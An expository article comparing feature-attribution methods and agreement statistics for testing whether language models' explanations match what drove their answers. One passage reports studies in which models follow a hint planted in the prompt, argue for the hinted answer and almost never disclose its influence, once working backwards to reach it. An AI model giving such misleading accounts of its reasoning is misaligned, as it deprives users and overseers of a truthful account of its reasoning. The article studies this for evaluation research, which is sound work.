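# Choosing Agreement Statistics for Comparing Feature Attributions Across Model Outputs

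## What comparing attributions for an answer and its explanation can show

Feature attribution methods score each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. Large language models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the parts are usually the tokens of the prompt. Developers use the scores to find out what a model relied on, for instance which passage of a source document led to an error in its summary.

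Language models will also explain their answers in words when asked. The explanation can read well but have little to do with what produced the answer. One way to check is to run feature attribution twice on the same prompt, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and see whether the same tokens rank highest.

Suppose a model is asked "Which metal melts in your hand on a warm day?" It answers "gallium" and, when asked why, writes that gallium melts at about 30 °C, which is cooler than skin. Attribution for the answer gives one number for each of the question's ten words, and these numbers form the *answer vector*. Attribution for the explanation gives another ten numbers for the same words, which form the *explanation vector*. An *agreement statistic*, such as cosine similarity or a rank correlation, turns the two vectors into one score. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni,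 Amir and colleagues, 2025) defines the comparison in this general form, as any function that takes two vectors of equal length and returns a number.

An explanation runs to many tokens, and a model produces them one at a time, so somebody has to decide what "contributed to the explanation" means. Admoni and colleagues attribute a single quantity, the log-probability of the whole output $y$ given the input $x$:

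$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) compute contributions for each output token separately and average them.

Either way, the term $y_{<t}$ is a complication, because every token the model has already written is an input to the next one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured this effect on 120 short factual questions with answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the remainder went to formatting markers. An explanation vector over the question therefore covers only part of what drove the explanation. The uncovered part may well be larger for a real explanation, which is longer than 16 tokens and often follows the answer.

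### How the methods assign contributions

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient measures how fast the output's score changes as each of these numbers changes. It has one entry for each number in the embedding, so the entries must be combined to give a single number per token. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) sums their absolute values, which discards information about whether a token pushed the score up or down.

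**Integrated Gradients.** A slope at one point can mislead: a token may have done its work already, so that small changes to it no longer matter. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral input $x_0$, for instance one whose embeddings are all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradient of the score $f$ along the way:

$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

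For sufficiently smooth functions the contributions add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$, the whole difference between the real input and the neutral one.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) blanks out random sets of tokens, records the output score each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the presence or absence of each token. Each token's coefficient is its contribution to the score. Admoni and colleagues used 500 altered inputs per output and replaced each missing word with a padding token.

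**SHAP.** This method borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players. For token $j$ in an input of $N$ tokens, it averages what the token adds to every possible subset $S$ of the others:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[val(S \cup \{j\}) - val(S)\big]$$

Here $val(S)$ is the model's output, say the probability of "gallium", given only the tokens in $S$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this probability is 0.1 with no words, 0.3 with "metal" alone, 0.2 with "melts" alone and 0.8 with both. "Metal" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. "Melts" adds 0.1 or 0.5, which averages to 0.3. These attributions and the starting 0.1 add up to 0.8, the probability with both words. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, so in practice researchers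 sample them. Parcalabescu and Frank's rule of $2p+1$ samples for $p$ tokens gives 21 samples for ten tokens.

### The argument behind the test

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the model's answer. Nobody has a ground truth to check this against, and human judges cannot supply one, because a judge who already knew what produced the answer would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore look for something measurable that should be true if an explanation is faithful.

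Agreement between attribution vectors is one candidate test of whether an explanation is faithful. If "metal" and "melts" led the model to answer "gallium", and the explanation accurately describes what produced that answer, then those words should matter to the explanation too. If the model would have written the same justification with both words missing, something else produced the justification. Wiegreffe and colleagues called this property feature importance agreement. They worried that a large model trained both to answer questions and to imitate human explanations could learn to do each well without the two being related. Parcalabescu and Frank made the stronger claim that similar token contributions to the answer and explanation are a necessary condition for faithfulness.

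Parcalabescu and Frank call what their score measures *self-consistency*, which here means agreement between the inputs that drive the answer and the inputs that drive the explanation. They applied the same label to the older tests, which edit the prompt and check whether the answer and explanation still fit together. A model may pass an editing test only because no one has yet tried an edit that triggers its inconsistency. Comparing attributions gets closer to how the model handled its input, but it still does not show the computation between input and output, and Parcalabescu and Frank do not claim that their own measure tests faithfulness either.

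Self-consistency does not show whether an answer is correct. On one set of commonsense questions, Admoni and colleagues found that the average rank correlation between the two attribution vectors was 0.186 when the model's answer was right and 0.182 when it was wrong.

### Why agreement is at most a necessary condition

The explanation vector records which input tokens influenced the explanation's text, but not what the text claims. A false explanation will therefore score just as well as a true one if it draws on the tokens that influenced the answer.

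In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit a model so that one version encodes Berlin as the capital of France and another encodes London. Asked "Is Paris the capital of France?", both versions should answer no. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. Neither "Berlin" nor "London" appears in the question, so an explanation citing either city has to draw on "Paris", "capital" and "France". Those words also determine the answer, so attributions for the answer and the explanation could agree closely over the question whether or not the explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava give no token-level scores for these explanations, so the high agreement is an inference from the example.

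Planting a hint in the prompt leads to the same problem. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to the prompt. Models usually chose that answer and argued for it, though they would often have answered differently without the hint. Their explanations almost never mentioned its influence. In one trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", an analysis of the model's internals found that it had worked backwards, producing the intermediate value 0.8 because 0.8 leads to 4. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that a hint's influence is spread through the whole reasoning text. When researchers copied sentences from hinted reasoning into a prompt without the hint, the model became more likely to give the hinted answer, and the likelihood usually rose in small steps as they added more sentences.

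The hint would probably have a large weight in both vectors, so their agreement would be high even though the explanation never mentions the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In its examples, the reasoning visibly shifts towards the hinted answer. In one, an "electrical path" becomes a physical path that must stay unobstructed. If that step led the model to its answer, the text does describe part of how the model got there. The disagreement is over how much an explanation may leave out. An agreement score cannot help settle it, because the score would be the same whether or not the text mentioned the hint, provided the hint influenced the writing equally in both cases.

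Conversely, a faithful explanation can have low agreement with the answer, though such cases are easier to construct than to find in print. Suppose the words "metal" and "melts" in the prompt are enough to make the model answer gallium, the standard example of a metal with a low melting point. The model then explains, "Gallium is known for its low melting point. On a warm day the heat of your hand is enough to turn it liquid." The first sentence gives the true reason. The second is longer and depends on "hand", "warm" and "day". Averaging attributions over the whole explanation may therefore give those three words more weight than the two that produced the answer, which lowers agreement even though nothing in the explanation is false.

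Indirect evidence suggests that models draw on their input differently for explanations than for answers. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, tested four models from 2023 and 2024 that take both a picture and text as input. The picture contributed significantly more to the explanations than to the answers, and the gap widened when the model reasoned before answering. The explanations may have been partly made up after the fact, or a sentence about a picture may need the picture more than a one-word answer does. The contributions alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

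This is why "necessary" needs some slack. The claim is that tokens should contribute *similarly*, and no one has established how similar is similar enough. It also depends on what one takes faithfulness to require. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the general definition leaves this open. They compare three established criteria for explanations that consist of scored or selected input features:

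- whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input changes;
- whether the selected tokens are enough to support the output by themselves;
- whether the output weakens when those tokens are gone.

They prove that any two of these criteria will rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Criteria for judging prose explanations can conflict at least as much. If a faithful explanation has to depend on the same tokens as the answer, agreement between their attributions is close to the definition of faithfulness, but if it has to state the rule the model applied, agreement is only evidence of faithfulness.

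### Two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on attribution use the word "baseline" for two unrelated things. One is a placeholder for real input, such as the all-zeros input from which Integrated Gradients starts in Nguyen's experiments, or the padding token that replaces a missing word in Admoni and colleagues' LIME runs. The other is a point of comparison for results. Wiegreffe and colleagues remove tokens at random to see whether removing the highest-scored ones does more damage, and Zaman and Srivastava use 0.50, the success rate of a coin flip.

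From here on, *reference input* means the "absent" or neutral input against which a method measures a token's contribution, and *chance level* means the agreement expected between two unrelated attribution vectors. The distinction matters because changing the reference input changes the vectors and therefore the score, while changing the chance level only affects how to interpret the score. A score of 0.3 is a reasonably good result if unrelated vectors average 0, but it is barely above chance if they average 0.25.

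### The metal example

The numbers for the gallium question are invented. They are all positive for simplicity, though real contributions can be negative, and each column adds up to 100.

| Token | Answer | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| metal | 40 | 40 | 6 |
| melts | 24 | 24 | 5 |
| hand | 9 | 0 | 40 |
| warm | 8 | 1 | 24 |
| day | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Which | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| your | 4 | 5 | 4 |
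| in | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| on | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The attributions for Explanation 1 give "metal" and "melts" the same ranks as the attributions for the answer do, but reverse the order of the other eight words. The attributions for Explanation 2 shift most of the weight to "hand" and "warm".

Explanation 1 agrees better with the answer on how many points the top two words get, while Explanation 2 agrees better on the order of the words. "Metal" and "melts" have 64 of the answer's 100 points. They also have 64 in Explanation 1 but only 11 in Explanation 2, and the words that Explanation 1 reorders mostly have few points. Explanation 2 ranks "metal" and "melts" four places lower than the answer does but keeps the other eight words in the same relative order, whereas Explanation 1 reverses those eight.

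The statistics disagree as well. Cosine similarity, which the largest numbers dominate, prefers Explanation 1. Spearman correlation, which looks only at ranks, prefers Explanation 2. Anyone who reports a single score has already taken a side, and the statistic is only one of several choices to make before a score means anything. In the order in which they come up, the choices are:

1. the attribution method;
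2. the reference input, and the preparation of the two vectors: which tokens to keep, how to combine the contributions to a long explanation, what to do with negative numbers;
3. the agreement statistic;
4. the number of top features to compare, if the statistic looks only at the highest-scored tokens;
5. the chance level to hold the score against, and a check on its reliability, meaning how closely it repeats when someone measures the same thing again;
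6. the evidence, from outside the score, that higher agreement goes with a more faithful explanation.

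## How the published tests make the comparison

The first published test for language models does not compute an agreement statistic. Most later tests use cosine similarity, but they differ in the attribution method, in how they turn a long explanation into a single vector, and in what the model must write as its answer.

### Removing tokens and retraining

In 2020 Wiegreffe and colleagues tested T5-Base, a small language model with 220 million parameters. They trained it to write an answer followed by an explanation, using three datasets of answers and explanations supplied by people. In E-SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The other two datasets are versions of CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends,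 and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion".

Wiegreffe and colleagues used raw gradients as attributions. For each output token, they computed the gradient of its logit (the model's score for the token before conversion to a probability) with respect to each input token. They summed these gradients over the answer's tokens to get the answer vector, and over the explanation's tokens to get the explanation vector. They did not normalise the gradients before summing, so output tokens with larger gradients contribute more.

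They then used the two vectors to decide which tokens to remove, following a procedure called Remove and Retrain:

1. Rank each question's tokens by the answer vector and mask the top 10%.
2. Train a new model on the masked questions and measure the quality of its explanations.
3. Train another model with the same share of tokens masked at random, and compare.
4. Repeat with 20% and 30%.
5. Run everything in the other direction, masking by the explanation vector and measuring the accuracy of the answers.

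If the tokens that matter to the answer also matter to the explanation, masking them should damage the explanation more than masking random tokens. CoS-E questions average about 14 tokens, so 10% is one or two tokens and 30% is about four (own calculation).

Without retraining, a model may do badly simply because it has never seen gaps in its input. Retraining it on questions with gaps lets it adjust, so any remaining drop in performance is better evidence that the missing tokens carried information. However, the test then measures the effect of the gaps on a new model rather than on the one that produced the original explanations.

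Before testing each vector on the other output, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested it on its own. Masking tokens by the answer vector hurt the answers more than random masking did, and masking by the explanation vector did the same to the explanations. This suggested that the gradients identified tokens that mattered.

Accuracy is easy to measure for answers but not for explanations. For those, they trained two more models to predict the correct answer, one from the question and the explanation together and one from the question alone. The quality of the explanations is the difference in accuracy:

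$$\text{quality} = \text{acc}(\text{question} + \text{explanation}) - \text{acc}(\text{question})$$

On CoS-E version 1.0, human explanations raise accuracy by 21 points, while T5-Base's own explanations lower it by 6 points, even with nothing masked. Part of the reason may be that the measure uses the correct answer as its target, so a good explanation of a wrong answer still gets a bad score.

As masking increases, the explanations get worse and the score at first falls. Past some point, they are so garbled that they no longer affect the predicting model's output, and the score rises back towards zero. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore treat a lower score than under random masking as a sign of more damage before the turning point, and a higher score as a sign of more damage after it. With only three levels of masking, locating the turning point takes some judgement.

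The rule for passing is lenient. An effect in either direction is enough if it is "notably different from random", and Wiegreffe and colleagues give no numerical threshold for "notably".

T5-Base passed on all three datasets in both directions. Masking by the explanation vector lowered answer accuracy more than random masking did, but less than masking by the answer vector. Masking by the answer vector also degraded the explanations more than random masking did. Because these results are curves rather than a single score, it is hard to say how strong the agreement was or to compare T5-Base with another model.

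Parcalabescu and Frank were surprised that the explanations passed. They suspected that the reasons included loose thresholds and a set of design choices that Wiegreffe and colleagues had neither justified well nor varied.

The metal example gives an idea of how loose the rule is. A word's points in the answer vector can serve as a rough estimate of the damage that removing it would do. Removing the answer's own top two words takes away 64 of the 100 points, and removing two random words takes away 20 on average. If an explanation vector simply favoured nouns, its top two words would be any two of "metal", "hand" and "day". Removing those takes away 37 points on average, well above random, although the choice had nothing to do with how the model answered (own calculations). A shared preference for nouns could therefore be enough to pass.

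Explanation 2 would still fail the test. Its top two words, "hand" and "warm", have 17 of the answer's points, and the answer's top two words have 11 of Explanation 2's points. Both figures are below the random average of 20. This single-question example is only a sketch, because the real test involves retraining on a whole dataset.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Combining three levels of masking with three ways of choosing the tokens requires nine new models per dataset (own calculation). That was manageable with T5-Base, which took under an hour to train on CoS-E and around 30 hours on E-SNLI, but it is impractical for today's large models. Later tests compare the two vectors directly, without retraining.

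### Comparing the vectors directly

Direct comparison is the older idea. Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, built a model that answers questions about pictures and explains its answers. They applied Grad-CAM, a gradient method that marks the parts of a picture that mattered to an output, once to the answer and once to the explanation, and used the cosine similarity of the two results as the score.

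Their second measure used LIME to find the image segments that influenced the answer, then checked whether the nouns in the explanation referred to similar segments. This partly solves the problem that an explanation vector contains no information about what the text claims. However, the measure relies on details of their model, as Ambsdorf (2022) points out in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, so it does not carry over easily to other models.

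Ambsdorf kept the cosine but replaced Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients, which does not rely on the slope at a single point. The model in his experiments uses one network to answer and another to explain, and the two can split the same word into different tokens. "Splendour", for instance, becomes four tokens in one and two in the other. He therefore summed the token contributions within each word before comparing. For the explanation, he also summed each word's contributions over all the generated tokens.

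He computed one cosine for the words of the question and another for the picture, then averaged them and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1+\cos_{\text{text}}}{2} + \frac{1+\cos_{\text{image}}}{2}\right]$$

The rescaling loses no information, but it can mislead readers who do not know about it. Two cosines of 0 give a score of 0.5, and two cosines of 0.18 give 0.59, which looks like much better agreement than 0.18 (own calculation).

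### CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank extended direct comparison to general-purpose language models with a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares Shapley values using cosine similarity. They did this partly because the older tests, which edit the prompt, disagreed with each other. On E-SNLI, between 1% and 65% of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations passed, depending on the test.

In one of their examples, the model has to choose which of two statements is against common sense: (A) lobsters live in the ocean, or (B) lobsters live in the mountains. The model chooses (B) and is given a second prompt to explain its choice. Each token $t$ the model writes has a Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for each token $j$ of the question.

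These values are larger for some output tokens than for others, so the first step is to normalise them:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

Dividing by the sum of absolute values keeps negative contributions negative. The sum includes only contributions from the original question. CC-SHAP leaves out the words "Why did you choose (B)?" because, although they also influence the explanation, they have no counterpart in the answer vector.

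The second step averages over the $T$ tokens of the output, which gives one number per question token:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t$$

The third step is the cosine similarity between the answer vector $c^{a}$ and the explanation vector $c^{e}$:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j c_j^{a}\, c_j^{e}}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^{e})^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Parcalabescu and Frank write it as one minus the cosine distance, which is the same thing.

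Normalising changes the result more than one might expect. Take the earlier Shapley values for "gallium", 0.4 for "metal" and 0.3 for "melts", and suppose that the explanation has just two tokens, with invented values:

| Output token | metal | melts | metal, normalised | melts, normalised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| Explanation, first token | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
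| Explanation, second token | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Explanation, average | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The cosine is 0.98 with normalised values and 0.85 without (own calculation). The question contributes much less to the first explanation token than to the second (0.08 in total against 0.50), but normalising gives the two tokens equal weight, so a token that hardly depends on the question could distort the average. Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for such tokens and found very few.

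They ran CC-SHAP on 11 open models: base and chat versions of LLaMA 2 (7B and 13B), Mistral 7B and Falcon (7B and 40B), plus the much older GPT-2. Commercial models were a poor fit because the method needs many runs per example and access to the logits. They tested the models on five tasks with 100 examples each. Besides E-SNLI and the common-sense statements, the models had to judge causes, work out what a pronoun refers to, and put five objects in order from a set of clues.

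The average scores on E-SNLI, for explanations that the model wrote after its answer, were:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | – |

Across all five tasks, the averages range from −0.27 to 0.26, and from −0.37 to 0.35 when the model reasons before it answers. These values are low on a scale that goes up to 1, but Parcalabescu and Frank highlight anything from 0.10 upwards as high.

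The clearest pattern is that chat versions score higher than their base models. For explanations written after the answer, this holds in all 15 comparisons for LLaMA 2 and Mistral (own count). The pattern is less regular for Falcon, and model size makes no consistent difference.

The meaning of the chat models' higher scores is less clear, because some of the models could barely do the tasks. Guessing would give 33% accuracy on E-SNLI. LLaMA 2 7B got 23% and its chat version 21%, so the chat version had a higher agreement score without being any more accurate. If the answers are close to guesses, there may be little reason behind them for an explanation to share.

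This design has the advantage of keeping both vectors available for inspection. Parcalabescu and Frank inserted the word "outside" into a question about reading and compared the contributions before and after. In four of the five models they examined, the contributions to the answer stayed similar while the contributions to the explanation changed. In GPT-2, neither changed much. This single example shows how a score could drop because the contributions to the explanation changed while those to the answer did not. The cosine alone would not distinguish this from a change in the contributions to the answer.

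### Adding pictures

The picture experiments mentioned earlier come from Parcalabescu and Frank's extension of CC-SHAP, published at ICLR 2025. The four models have 7 billion parameters each. The picture is split into patches, and each patch gets a Shapley value just as a word does. Parcalabescu and Frank chose the number of patches so that the picture and the text would be about equally long, which usually meant 36 patches.

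The models were tested on two kinds of task, with 100 random examples per dataset. In free-form tasks such as VQA (visual question answering), they generated an answer to a question about a picture instead of choosing from set options. In caption tasks, mostly from the VALSE benchmark, they chose between a correct caption and one with a small phrase changed. The table gives the text's share of the total contribution, first for the answer and then for the explanation, along with the CC-SHAP score. All the explanations came after the answer.

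| Model | VQA, text share | VQA, CC-SHAP | Captions, text share | Captions, CC-SHAP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BakLLaVA | 87% → 63% | 0.22 | 88% → 71% | −0.04 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% → 69% | −0.07 | 96% → 85% | −0.06 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% → 84% | 0.12 | 91% → 87% | −0.05 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% → 83% | 0.43 | 87% → 85% | 0.12 |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than the text-only ones. They attribute this partly to the shift towards the picture during explanation. mPLUG-Owl3 fits that account, since it has the smallest shift and the highest scores.

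The rest of the table fits it less well. On VQA, BakLLaVA shifts by 24 points and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna by only 5, but BakLLaVA has the higher score. BakLLaVA also shifts more on VQA than on the captions, yet its score is much higher on VQA. Something else must be lowering the caption scores, possibly the form of the answer. In the caption tasks, the prompt ends with an opening bracket and the model only has to supply A or B. The parts of the input that decide between two letters may differ a lot from those that shape a sentence of explanation, even if the explanation is faithful. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this is only a possibility, but it is still a reason not to compare CC-SHAP scores between a multiple-choice task and a free-form one.

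Parcalabescu and Frank make another uncertain choice when they average over output tokens. They expect all tokens to be equally important, but say they cannot show that averaging is better than the alternatives.

The extension is also slow. It takes about 7 minutes per example on a single GPU, compared with around 4 minutes for the text-only version. It takes about 25 minutes for the two LLaVA-NeXT models, which process each picture at five resolutions.

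### Scaling up

Scoring 428,000 explanations at 4 minutes each would take more than three years of continuous computing (own calculation). Admoni and colleagues wanted a collection of that size, partly to train models on the scores, so they chose faster attribution methods. They published the resulting Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank in July 2026 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It contains over 85,000 answers with 428,000 explanations, and attribution vectors for all of them.

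The questions come from four multiple-choice datasets. ECQA has 10,882 questions, ARC-Easy 5,197, CODAH 2,776 and ARC-Challenge 2,590, for a total of 21,445. The 85,000 answers are about four times that total, which matches counting each question once for every combination of two models and two attribution methods (own calculation). There are therefore far fewer distinct questions than answers, though still far more than the 500 used for CC-SHAP.

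The two models are LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each question goes through the same steps:

1. The model reads the question and its options, and writes the letter and the text of the option it considers most plausible.
2. A second prompt repeats the question, adds the model's answer and asks for a brief explanation. The model writes five of these, with some randomness so that they differ.
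3. An attribution method computes one vector for the answer and one for each explanation, using the log-probability of the whole output as the quantity to explain.
4. Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation score each explanation vector against the answer vector.

The highest- and lowest-scoring explanations then serve as training data.

One of the attribution methods is LIME, run with 500 altered inputs for each of the six outputs, or 3,000 per question (own calculation). The other is Layer Integrated Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that works on a chosen layer of the network. Here it starts from a reference embedding and approximates the integral in 25 steps.

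Admoni and colleagues used a speed-optimised version of the models for LIME and the original version for Integrated Gradients. The weights are identical, but the 8B model got 71% of the ECQA questions right in the LIME runs and 67% in the Integrated Gradients runs, so some of its answers must have differed. A difference in agreement between the two methods may be partly due to this.

Formatting markers stay fixed while LIME alters the other tokens, and they do not enter the scores. The main text of the paper lists punctuation among the excluded tokens too, but according to the appendix, the main experiments keep it. Anyone reproducing the scores would have to check the code, because commas and full stops, if included, also take up ranks in a Spearman correlation.

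Two features of the prompts could raise agreement for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. First, the model has to write out the text of the option it chose, which probably gives that option's words a large weight in the answer vector. An explanation that repeats the option would also give those words a large weight, whatever had led the model to choose it. Second, the explanation prompt includes an instruction to rely only on the information in the question and the options. This may well make the explanation draw more on the input tokens, and a user who simply asked "why?" could get an explanation with a lower score. Admoni and colleagues do not report a comparison with other prompts, so the size of either effect is unknown.

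With LIME, the 8B model's explanations on ECQA have an average cosine of 0.08 and an average Spearman correlation of 0.18. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman. Among the five explanations of the same answer, the lowest Spearman correlation is 0.05 on average and the highest is 0.32, though part of that spread may be noise in LIME. A test that collects only one explanation per answer could get a score anywhere in that range, so the number of explanations should also be reported.

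### The choices side by side

Only the removal test measures a chance level, by masking tokens at random. Parcalabescu and Frank read a CC-SHAP score of 0 as no self-consistency, which assumes that unrelated vectors would score 0 on average. The removal test is also the only one that needs a value for k, because the others compare the full vectors.

| Test | Attribution method | Reference input | Agreement statistic | k | Chance level |
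|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Mooney | Grad-CAM | None | Cosine similarity over the picture | All features | None reported |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Raw gradients | None for the gradients; mask tokens for the removal | None; damage to the other output after retraining | Top 10, 20 and 30% | Random removal |
| Ambsdorf | Integrated Gradients | Zero values or padding tokens, which he describes as common choices | Average of a text cosine and an image cosine, rescaled to 0–1 | All words and image features | None reported |
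| Parcalabescu and Frank, with or without pictures | SHAP | Masked or deleted tokens | Cosine similarity | All question tokens and image patches | Assumed to be 0 |
| Admoni and colleagues | LIME; Layer Integrated Gradients | Padding tokens; a reference embedding | Cosine similarity and Spearman correlation | All tokens except formatting markers | None reported |

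## Choosing the attribution method

An agreement score compares the attributions for two outputs, but attribution methods often give different results for a single output. Two methods applied to the same model, prompt and answer may rank different words highest.

### Disagreement about one output

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most of them used "disagree" to mean that the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought the raw numbers could not be compared across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

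Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling) and four that use gradients. Their text model was an LSTM, an older type of network than today's language models, trained to sort news items by topic. They compared each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of the average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words met the strict criterion of being in both lists at the same position. Counting shared words in any position, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input had 61% in common. Over all the words, LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

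*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP, Deep-SHAP and attention weights. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back to the tokens. Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients. Attention weights control how much a model draws on each token as it processes the others. In most cases, none of the methods agreed.

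In the follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues trained an LSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), on five datasets. Two involved judging the sentiment of film reviews, and three involved comparing pairs of sentences. They used Kendall's correlation to measure agreement on 500 examples from each dataset. This is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

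The five attribution methods form ten pairs. On DistilBERT, only the two pairs whose methods share most of their construction agreed to any real extent. The average correlation was 0.48 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP and 0.52 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, while the other eight pairs averaged 0.11 (own calculations). Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.11 means that the two methods order about 55% of token pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was substantially higher on the LSTM.

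These models classify text, whereas an explanation is text that a model generates. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, applied four methods to models that write summaries, and scored whole sentences of the source article. On one dataset, attention and DeepLIFT shared 75% of their top 11 sentences, the most of any pair, and attention and LIME shared the least. The articles average 431 words, so 11 sentences may be half an article, and two halves chosen at random would share about 50% of their sentences.

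Evidence on newer models is more piecemeal:

- *PLEX* (2025) introduces a method for classifiers based on large language models and compares it with LIME on emotion detection. The top word was the same nearly 80% of the time, but the overlap was 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three.
- Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, scored edits to a model's internal activations with Integrated Gradients, then removed edits one at a time to measure their actual effect. The median Spearman correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.
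- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scores 116 internal features of a model instead of tokens. Two gradient methods and SHAP had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. The weights of a classifier trained on the same features correlated with none of them.

These figures are much higher than 0.11, but they do not show that disagreement has shrunk, because only the PLEX comparison concerns input words. Im and colleagues also calculated each correlation from only ten edits, five of which they picked for their large Integrated Gradients scores. Mixing extreme cases with random ones makes a high correlation easier to get. Even the size of an edit, which can be measured without an attribution method, had median correlations of 0.36 and 0.53 with the edit's effect.

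### Why the methods differ

Suppose a model outputs 1 if the input contains at least one of two words, and 0 otherwise. If the input contains both, how much does each word contribute to the output?

Suppose either of two words is enough to raise a model's output from 0 to 1, and a text contains both. Removing one word at a time doesn't change the output, so each word gets an attribution of zero. SHAP averages over both orders of adding the words. The first word added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets a half.

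Neither method is wrong. Removal measures whether the output would change if only one word were missing, and here it would not, so both words score zero. SHAP divides the whole output between the words, and by symmetry each gets half. Someone who wants to know which single edit would change the answer needs the zeros, but they would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the answer is based on, because they suggest that neither word mattered.

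The same split appears among the gradient methods. To take gradients, write the model as $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, where each $x$ runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The gradient for the first word is $1 - x_2$, which is zero when both words are present. Integrated Gradients averages it along the path from 0 to 1:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$$

LIME can give each word any credit in between, depending on how much extra weight it gives to altered inputs that are close to the original. If all four combinations of the two words count equally, each word gets a half. If the original has weight 1, the inputs missing one word have weight ½ and the input missing both has weight ¼, each word gets a third. As the weight of the input missing both words approaches zero, so does the credit (own calculations). Two people who both report "LIME" could therefore disagree about this model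 because of a setting neither mentions.

When words have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, removal gives them too much credit rather than too little, at least if the credits are expected to add up to the combined effect. In the earlier SHAP example, "metal" and "melts" together added 0.7 to the probability of "gallium", which SHAP split into 0.4 and 0.3. Removing "metal" alone lowers the probability by 0.6 and removing "melts" alone lowers it by 0.5, for a total of 1.1.

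Real prompts contain both situations. For example, a multiple-choice question may give several clues to the same option and also contain a "not" that matters only in combination with the word after it.

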